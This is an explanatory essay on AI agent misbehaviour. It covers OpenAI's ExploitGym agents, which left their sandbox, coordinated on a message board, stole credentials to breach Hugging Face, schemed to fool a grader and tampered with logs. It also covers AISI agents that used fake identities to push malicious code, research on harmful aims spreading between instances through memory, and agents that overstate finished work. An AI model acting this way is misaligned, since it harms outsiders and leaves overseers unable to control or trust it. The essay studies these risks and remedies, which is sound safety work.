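The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to cut the agent off from the internet and from other agents.

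The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI also let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents found they could leave notes for one another on a server they all downloaded software from. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

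OpenAI's and METR's accounts give this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access to the shared server, and takes it offline |
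| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
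| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

The agents moved much faster than either company responded. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on its servers. Hugging Face took about two days to shut them out, and OpenAI took more than eight days to connect the attack with its own test. Some agents had budgets for several days of work, and those running out of time passed their notes to others, so the pursuit lasted long enough to gain this access.

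### What were the agents trying to do?

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out every flag. They didn't use it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

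METR concluded that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how this grader worked. It used AI tools to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and about 60 had that as their main motive. For about 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It also noticed that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

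One explanation is that the agents were overzealous, meaning that they tried too hard to do what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI describes the attack as a byproduct of attempts to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). There is good evidence for this view. Tasks that had never been solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

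Training had rewarded this kind of persistence. OpenAI told one agent during training to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the original and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help others, which overzealousness doesn't explain. The group needed agents to run experiments on the grader that might ruin their own tasks. Some agents recruited volunteers and pressured agents that had little time left. One volunteer reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero. An agent that cared only about its own score might accept that argument, but many agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. During the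 episode, their aim grew from passing one test to helping the whole group beat the grader. OpenAI thinks this came from training models to cooperate through an official tool, a habit they then carried over to settings where nobody had asked them to cooperate.

The evidence in the Hugging Face case suggests that the agents did not misunderstand the scope of their task. The instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found many similar remarks in the transcripts it checked, and found no agent that decided the attack was part of the task. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents may still have confused one kind of permission with another, because they had learned in training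 to accept work from other agents in some settings.

The attack therefore counts as an episode of goal pursuit, even though the aim began with an assigned task. The agents planned over several days and knowingly worked toward unauthorised access. There is no sign that they sought it for anything beyond the test.

Instrumental convergence can apply to a short-lived goal when useful resources are close at hand. These agents collected passwords and administrator rights for a test that would end within days, because they could get and use them in that time. This weakens Grace's argument that it makes little sense to gather money or power for a goal that will soon expire, as in a timed game of chess.

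The attack also shows an odd kind of coherence. Whether an agent took part depended heavily on whether its context included the message board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority ever used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

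Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI discovered a similar problem in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability, deliberately run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 attempts with several models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

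The agents' most alarming act was an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

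The other 112 runs produced no attacks on strangers, so the same kind of test led to an attack about once in 12 attempts. The chance must have varied between models, since nearly all the attacks came from one of them. A small test could easily have missed such irregular behaviour, but a run that goes wrong can still be persistent and well organised.

A misunderstanding about scope is more plausible here than at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. An agent might even have thought the people it met online were part of the exercise, like the model in Amodei's example that thinks it is inside a video game. If so, it would have been using the fake identities to deceive what it thought were characters in a game, but the maintainer would still have received the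 same messages.

### Why was the harm limited?

The attack on Hugging Face was serious but far from a catastrophe. Agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines, took login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never became part of released software. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

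One reason is that the agents were looking for information. Wrecking Hugging Face's servers would not have helped them and might have destroyed what they were looking for. Some also showed restraint. One agent obtained a key that could delete or restart running machines, but decided not to do either because of the ethical risks, though it kept exploring. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data because it considered this manipulative. METR found that scruples like these rarely limited what agents did.

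Luck also played a part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face's lockout came a day later, when activity had already fallen sharply.

Companies can also make stolen passwords useless by replacing them, as Hugging Face did with at least some of those the agents had taken. But an episode can leave behind material that other agents use later. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left on the shared server and used it to regain administrator access.

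None of this shows what the agents would have done if they had believed that destroying something would help them pass. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse under other circumstances, and OpenAI's account doesn't settle it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That seems a reasonable judgement about how agents can behave, but the attack is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the agents' restraint and the modest value of the target may both have affected the outcome.

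The size of the harm depends on what can be done within a short project. Destroying equipment in a power grid might take hours once an attacker is inside, and some of that equipment takes months to replace. Cooling Tower shows that a model can complete a simulated attack on an industrial system, but not that it could do so against a working plant with engineers on duty. Making a dangerous virus would take much longer because the laboratory work can't be hurried, and people would have more chances to notice. A short episode could therefore more plausibly wreck a power grid than cause an epidemic. Permanent loss of human control is even less plausible, since people would keep responding after the episode ended.

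### Shortening the response

Stopping an attack takes several steps, and the two incidents went wrong at different ones. AISI's staff were slow to notice. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July before they spotted unusual data leaving their systems, and they began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI's staff had noticed something by 27 June and linked it to the right test, but they let the test continue. After the outage in July, the managers in charge of security did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour require a response and who has the authority to stop a test.

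Agents may also try to delay the response by hiding what they have done. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose records it read were interested in tampering with those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. But the same methods could mislead anyone relying on the records to work out what happened.

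A check before each action could stop an attack before it does any damage. OpenAI tells customers to use a second model to review an agent's riskier steps, and in its first experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested. OpenAI also found that its models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym when they had the software and instructions it gives customers. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests of its safeguards, which it designed after the incident. Even after a hundredfold reduction, some risk remains if agents attempt enough difficult tasks, and the safeguards can't help when a developer removes them to test a model's full ability.

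The reviewer also has to recognise an attack. There was so much text that METR had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The copy that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another copy to look again, it replied that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

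## Can a rare harmful aim spread from one instance to others?

An aim that arises in one instance normally disappears when that instance's context ends. But other instances may adopt it if something carries it into their contexts, as the message board did in the attack on Hugging Face. This is deployment-time spread, in which a harmful disposition passes from some instances to others while the model is in use. It can happen without any change to the weights, so the model could still pass every test it passed before release, as long as the tests don't include the text that carries the aim.

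### Harmful in some contexts only

A model can be harmless in nearly all contexts and harmful in a few. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such models in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Then they asked it general questions, with and without a mention of fish or the sea. The model never gave a harmful answer to a user who wanted to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make one in the maritime industry. It gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

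In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were computer code with hidden security flaws. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on the flawed code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models looked safe on the usual tests, but could still give harmful answers when the request resembled the code they had trained on. These models are artificial, but harmful examples that slip into a real model's training would also be mixed with harmless ones, so real models could also have hidden conditions under which they give harmful answers.

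In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) found a different split, between what models say and what they do, in models that nobody had corrupted. During an earlier test at AISI, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. The researchers restarted the model in a simulation from the moment before the attack. Long-running agents work from a summary of their earlier steps, and the researchers added facts to this summary, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other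 models in the study also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would do harm.

This weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the exercise. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information to test this. Either way, a model's answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

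### How a rare aim could become common

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that a harmful aim could begin in a few contexts and end up in most of them. The argument has four steps:

1. An aim arises in one instance, in some rare context.
2. That instance records the aim, deliberately or not, in a place where other instances will read it.
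3. Some later instances adopt the aim, and some of these record it again.
4. Over many rounds, long-term aims win out over short-term ones, because an instance that wants something far in the future has a reason to recruit others to work toward it.

Mallen imagines an instance that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something small about this, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory that people can't read, urging later instances to care more about the matter. Over time the aim might grow strong enough to make instances secretly tamper with the training of future models.

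Much of the argument depends on the fourth step. An instance that only wants to pass its current test gains nothing from recruits that arrive after the test ends. A short-term aim can still spread, as it did when the agents in the Hugging Face attack recruited one another, but instances have no reason to keep spreading it once the test is over.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests several ways in which an ambitious aim might start. It could arise by chance, or an instance might receive a task so ambitious that it seems to justify large effects on the world. An instance that has covered up a mistake might then have to hide the cover-up, and so have more and more to lose if anyone finds out. An instance that learned in training to seek a high score might notice that nobody is scoring it any more and settle on some unpredictable aim instead.

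This route to a consistent harmful aim may require less ability than scheming. A schemer that has its aim by the end of training must hide it through most of its developer's tests. An aim that first appears in real use did not exist when those tests were run, as Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out.

### Channels between instances

**Long-term memory.** Many agents can keep notes that their software loads at the start of every later session. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a harmful aim could spread this way, using 20 scenarios and 11 models. In one scenario, the first agent's instructions lead it to see a team's wiki folder as dangerous and in need of deletion. It has no tool for deleting files, so it writes the task into its memory. A second agent, which has ordinary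 instructions, an unrelated job and a tool for deleting files, reads the note and deletes the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides.

When the first agent's instructions stated the harmful aim, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the instructions described only the first agent's values and beliefs, the second agent did so in 18%. In control runs, where the first agent had normal instructions, it never did. The researchers had used an automated search to find the instructions that worked best in each case. The percentages therefore measure how well memory can pass on an aim that an agent already has, not how often such an aim would arise.

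Some of these notes stayed effective over many sessions. In eight cases, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents and let the memory fill with other notes. In five of them, the harmful note was still almost as effective as if the second agent had received it directly.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied memory in a messier setting. They gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server, and files the agents could rewrite, which held their memories and standing instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail. Among other failures, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. But humans started most of the agents' actions, and many of those humans were trying to cause trouble. The agents rarely used the tools that would have let them pursue a project on their own, and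 tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions. The study is evidence that agents can pass on unsafe practices, but not that they would develop and spread a lasting aim by themselves.

**Shared files and codebases.** Agents can also leave messages in places not meant for communication. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the first agents wrote their aims into ordinary files, and later agents still acted on them in 11% of runs. This happened less often than with the memory tool, mainly because the second agent had to come across the file during other work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how public software for testing agents keeps separate runs apart. In one common set-up, two supposedly independent environments could send text to each other under the default settings. Another set-up blocked such connections.

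**Public text.** An agent that searches the web can read what earlier instances wrote, or what people wrote about them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and made Grok too ready to follow the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Days later, some users who asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname got the answer "Hitler". According to xAI, the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found posts about the earlier episode.

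Mallen treats the episode as a real case of a stray character trait spreading during use. The first outburst is a doubtful example because a single update affected every reply at once, which can explain the outburst without any spread. The surname is a better example because it passed through public text to a different model. But it was only a name, with no plan behind it, and people noticed it quickly.

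**Continued training.** A developer might train a model every few days on recent conversations and code, so that it knows about them without needing them in its context. A harmful aim in that material could then enter the weights and reach every instance. If people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the good ones, an instance has no obvious way to pass on a message, because the raters decide what to strengthen. The danger is greater when the model learns directly from text its own instances wrote. The experiment with the poisoned recipes suggests that the aim might then appear only in contexts like those it came from, which would make it hard to find.

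An instance that broke into its developer's systems might affect many others directly, without these channels, by changing the system prompt or the servers that run the model.

### Do instances adopt what they inherit?

For a harmful aim to spread, later instances must also go along with what they read. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 invented records of agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Each record was cut off partway and presented to a model as its own history. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time, against about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models generally did better, even when they were smaller. Most models mentioned the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so about half the time. If an instance drops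 a harmful plan without mentioning it, the plan stays in the record, where later instances can read it.

The good results may be partly due to the design of the test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it answered no in 88% of cases. A model that can tell it didn't write the messages may behave differently when the misdeeds really are its own. Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 would generally continue copying itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had started.

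Wu and colleagues got much worse results with a different design. They gave agents a record that ended just as the previous agent was about to take a harmful action, and told them only to continue. Across four models, the agents then did harm in 40% to 95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% when they started the same kind of work normally. They also did harm more often this way than when asked to directly. A model that almost never starts a harmful plan may therefore still be quite likely to carry out one that a previous agent left unfinished. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so the figures are rough, but the contrast is large.

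### When does spread sustain itself?

The outcome depends on R, the average number of other instances that each affected instance affects. One affected instance affects R others, they affect R² more, and the *n*th generation contains Rⁿ instances. If R is below 1, the generations shrink, and the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.8, the total is 5 instances. At R = 1.2, the total grows without limit in this simple model. The fiftieth generation contains 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, instances, and the total by then is about 55,000. Fifty generations take about seven weeks if each lasts a day, or about two days if each lasts an hour.

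Wu and colleagues write R as the number of instances that an affected one reaches before someone corrects or stops it, multiplied by the share of them that adopt the aim. If it reaches 20 others, R is 0.8 when 4% adopt the aim and 1.2 when 6% do. A developer who ran 100 tests would expect four adoptions in the first case and six in the second, too small a difference to tell the cases apart. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 continued a harmful plan in about 6% of the records, but taking one more step in such a plan is much less than adopting an aim and passing it on.

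When R is below 1, spread multiplies the number of instances with the aim by a limited factor. If an aim arises in one instance in a million and R is 0.8, about five in a million end up with it. When R is above 1, the original rate matters much less, because a single start may be enough for the aim to spread widely. Many starts would still die out by chance. If the number of instances that each one affects follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, about 69% of outbreaks die out, but the chance that ten independent outbreaks all die out is only about 2%.

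The simple model overestimates how long growth can last. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that people designed to spread between agents. R fell below 1 as the attack ran out of unaffected agents. Spread was also uneven: 53% of the 318 infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. With spread this uneven, most outbreaks would die out early and a few would grow fast. Nobody has measured R for an aim that arose by accident.

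### Why the risk may be low for now

Mallen considers deployment-time spread the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently hostile, but "still quite unlikely right now". Mallen thinks today's systems are too unreliable, too poor at hiding what they do and too weak at long-term planning. Experiments by Das and colleagues partly support this. Second agents often tried to carry out an inherited aim when it was impossible or when a detector was monitoring them, which would give them away. But in about half of the successful runs, they left the harmful act out of what they told the user.

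The most harmful aims also spread less well. In the three most harmful of the scenarios with 100 intervening sessions, the aim did not last. In one, which involved copying the model's weights to an outside computer, a later agent recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning into the memory. Corrections can therefore spread too, and other instances may most easily reject an aim that would plainly lead to a catastrophe.

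A developer can also wipe an agent's memory and restart it from the original weights, which is impossible with people in an epidemic. This is a strong advantage, but someone first has to notice the problem. Wiping the memory also destroys useful notes and leaves any copies of the aim in shared files, where new instances could pick it up again.

Another reason for doubt is that selection is weaker in use than in training. Training adjusts a model's weights over a huge number of attempts, strengthening whatever scores well. A note in a memory file gets no such reinforcement, and other notes may crowd it out. In one of Das and colleagues' cases, the harmful action became rarer as unrelated notes piled up. An aim is therefore unlikely to become much better at spreading through many small improvements. Weak selection is less reassuring when a capable instance sets out to spread an aim, because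 that instance can plan how to do it. Mallen thinks spreading may in some ways be easier in use than in training.

### Remedies and risk reports

Most of the proposed remedies reduce either the number of instances an aim can reach or the time it has to spread. Developers can give groups of instances separate memories, delete memories regularly and prevent agents from communicating in ways that people can't read. A few agents may do most of the spreading, so checking the notes of the most widely read agents could be especially useful. Mallen also recommends using a copy of the same model as a monitor and denying it access to the shared memory, so that it would not have read the harmful note. However, this monitor may lack the information to recognise a bad action.

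Other measures make instances less likely to adopt an aim. *Mind Viruses* (2026), an experiment on ideas that spread between agents, found that a paragraph warning about such ideas made agents immune. Some of these agents also talked affected agents out of the idea. Agents with no task and no defined character were the most susceptible. It is unclear whether a warning would work as well against an aim that looks like an ordinary working rule. Das and colleagues had another AI model screen notes before they entered the memory, which roughly halved the spread. The model caught openly harmful notes more reliably than subtle ones.

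Mallen also suggests repeating safety tests while a system is in use, because the memory it builds up over months is hard to reproduce beforehand. Researchers could also let a team control a small, random share of an AI system's actions and see whether the team can spread a harmful aim to the rest. This would resemble the threat more closely than the usual test, in which the team controls every action.

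Redwood Research compared several developers' risk reports and found that only Anthropic's, on Claude Mythos, discussed the spread of harmful aims during use. Reports from OpenAI on GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.1 and xAI on Grok 4.1 did not, even though xAI had already had the "MechaHitler" episode. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't mention spread. Anthropic's main argument was that Mythos was not careful or strategic enough to spread an aim without anyone noticing. Mallen largely agreed but expected this to stop being true soon, and criticised Anthropic for leaving the issue out of its overall assessment. A clean record from earlier models would be a poor substitute for assessing the risk, because greater ability is what would make this kind of spread possible.

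Tests before release measure the dispositions that instances start with. A model's instances might show no common aim in thousands of these tests and still come to share one after months of reading each other's notes. A population of instances could pursue one lasting aim even if none ran for longer than a day, just as a football club can keep up a rivalry for a century although every player leaves within a few years. The population would then have the goal coherence that the standard argument assumes, and it could keep resisting people's attempts to regain control, because new instances would take up the aim whenever people stopped the old ones. There is no known case of a long-term aim spreading like this, but evidence that a model is inconsistent at release does little to rule it out.

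## Can careless AI work cause a catastrophe without any hostile act?

AI instances can do lasting damage together without sharing an aim. They may all do their work somewhat worse than they report, while people rely on the reports. Suppose a developer asks AI agents to test a monitor, a program that watches other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The agents try the attacks that are easy to stage, skip those that would take days to prepare, and report that the testing is complete. The developer trusts the report and uses the monitor on a more powerful model. Nobody learns which attacks the agents skipped until that model carries out one of them.

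AI developers already use agents for much of their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. According to Secure AI Now's summary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Google reported AI assistance in almost all work that involves writing code, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what agents do. These statements are about the companies' work in general, which may include writing safety tests and monitors, since those are also software.

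### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described the problem at length in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and in his experience they often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down whatever had gone wrong.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could do other things while it waited and a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model didn't add any way to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion,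 it answered that it had not.

The models often admitted a fault as soon as he asked about it. One model wrote a set of multi-step questions that included the answer to one of the steps in the question itself. It showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the problem, but pointed it out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt tried to force Opus 4.5 to finish its work by giving it a checklist and letting it stop only after it wrote that it had completed every item. Sometimes it wrote this when it hadn't. It also cited nonexistent time limits as a reason for leaving things out. He eventually found methods that mostly worked, but they made the work slower and more bloated.

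Greenblatt also used separate instances as reviewers. They usually described simple work accurately, but misleading write-ups persuaded some of them, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. In one project, several instances worked in parallel to raise a score, and one cheated. Greenblatt asked another instance to combine their methods and describe how they differed. It combined them without clearly flagging the cheating, and he spent time improving the result before he found out. When he asked, the instance immediately identified one method as cheating.

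Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, rather than from a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage. In training, developers reward models on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader can't see what is missing, a model that quietly skips the hardest part may score better than one that tries it, fails and admits the failure. Such a model is far from a stable optimizer, but Greenblatt still thinks the problem would be "existentially catastrophic if not solved".

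His evidence is mostly his own experience with two models. He often gave them tasks at the limit of their abilities and let them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects ordinary programming with a person closely involved to go better. He admits that he is often guessing whether a failure came from bad motives or lack of skill. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less.

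### How often do reports overstate the work?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models on something easier to check. They asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report what they had covered. Each collection fit in the model's context. The researchers then used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. They also planted faults in the files to see how many the agents would report.

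| What the agent did | Reviews (of 1,140) | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files out but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most faults, but they were the least misleading, because their users would know that someone had to check again. Of the 988 reviews in which the agent admitted no gap, 622 (63%) had a gap.

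More capable models from the same company were not clearly more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to split the work among subagents (further instances that each do part of it) increased the number of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues warn against treating these rates as typical. They used only five scenarios, and designed them to be demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

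The problem also appears in ordinary use, though less often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 162 (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. One agent claimed to have repaired a database that was missing its tables, but its code threw away every instruction that would have created them. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. According to Smyth and colleagues, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that inaccurate reports made up about 23% of the episodes in which agents failed their users.

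### Good engineering, poor research

Much safety work is research, and it is harder to tell whether research is any good than to check whether an agent opened a file. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors then graded the results.

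The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The agents also consulted an AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision and raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

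Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, which complicates Greenblatt's account. The agents dropped exciting claims when their experiments didn't support them. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to check, caught every one. The research in these papers was poor even though the agents were fairly honest.

One of the mistakes would be especially dangerous in safety work. An agent had to design a way to detect when a model's data no longer resembled the data it was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Safety assurances often have the same form. If an agent tries six ways of getting past a monitor, fails each time and concludes that nobody can get past it, the developer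 is reassured on very little evidence.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the researchers were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, and they declare this bias. But the researchers got a similar result when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

Careless work would do less harm if agents could tell people which results to doubt. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that consistency had improved little over two years, also asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. The newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on general-assistant tasks, they were not noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80% confidence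 in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 20 failures.

### Why safety work would suffer more

Research that makes AI more capable is usually easier to check than safety research. If an agent claims to have sped up training, a developer can time it. Safety researchers often have no such test, because a model may behave well for the wrong reasons and experts disagree about what evidence would settle the question. So an agent that works well only where someone can check the result will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Developers may also need a more capable, and therefore more dangerous, model to get the same amount of useful safety work. Greenblatt thinks safety work currently suffers only modestly more than capabilities work, but he expects the difference to grow as companies fix the faults that bother their customers most.

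Careless work matters a great deal because many plans for safe AI involve handing safety research over to AI systems once they outperform people, with each generation making the next one safe. Greenblatt thinks there will be few good alternatives at that point without a lot more time. But judging whether the handover is going well is the kind of open-ended question on which current models do badly. He expects a period he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable systems do poor but impressive-looking work wherever the work is hard to check. He thinks people could probably notice this, but that AI companies would be biased against noticing it.

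Mallen reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seeking AIs, systems whose main goal is to do well in training and tests. Such a system would try hard only in ways that someone might check. Mallen calls the result Potemkin work, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. As the system gets better at satisfying the checks, passing them becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. Mallen notes that a model with no such motive might produce the same work, because training gave it too little feedback on tasks that are hard to grade. He adds that if safety depends mostly on people having enough time to do the research themselves, careless agents might help by slowing AI development.

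Careless safety work does no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose that each new model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault. Careful testing catches nine such faults out of ten, so there is a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model each time. Careless testing catches only five out of ten, so the chance is 5%, although the test reports look the same. Over ten releases, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is

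- 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with careful testing;
- 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with careless testing.

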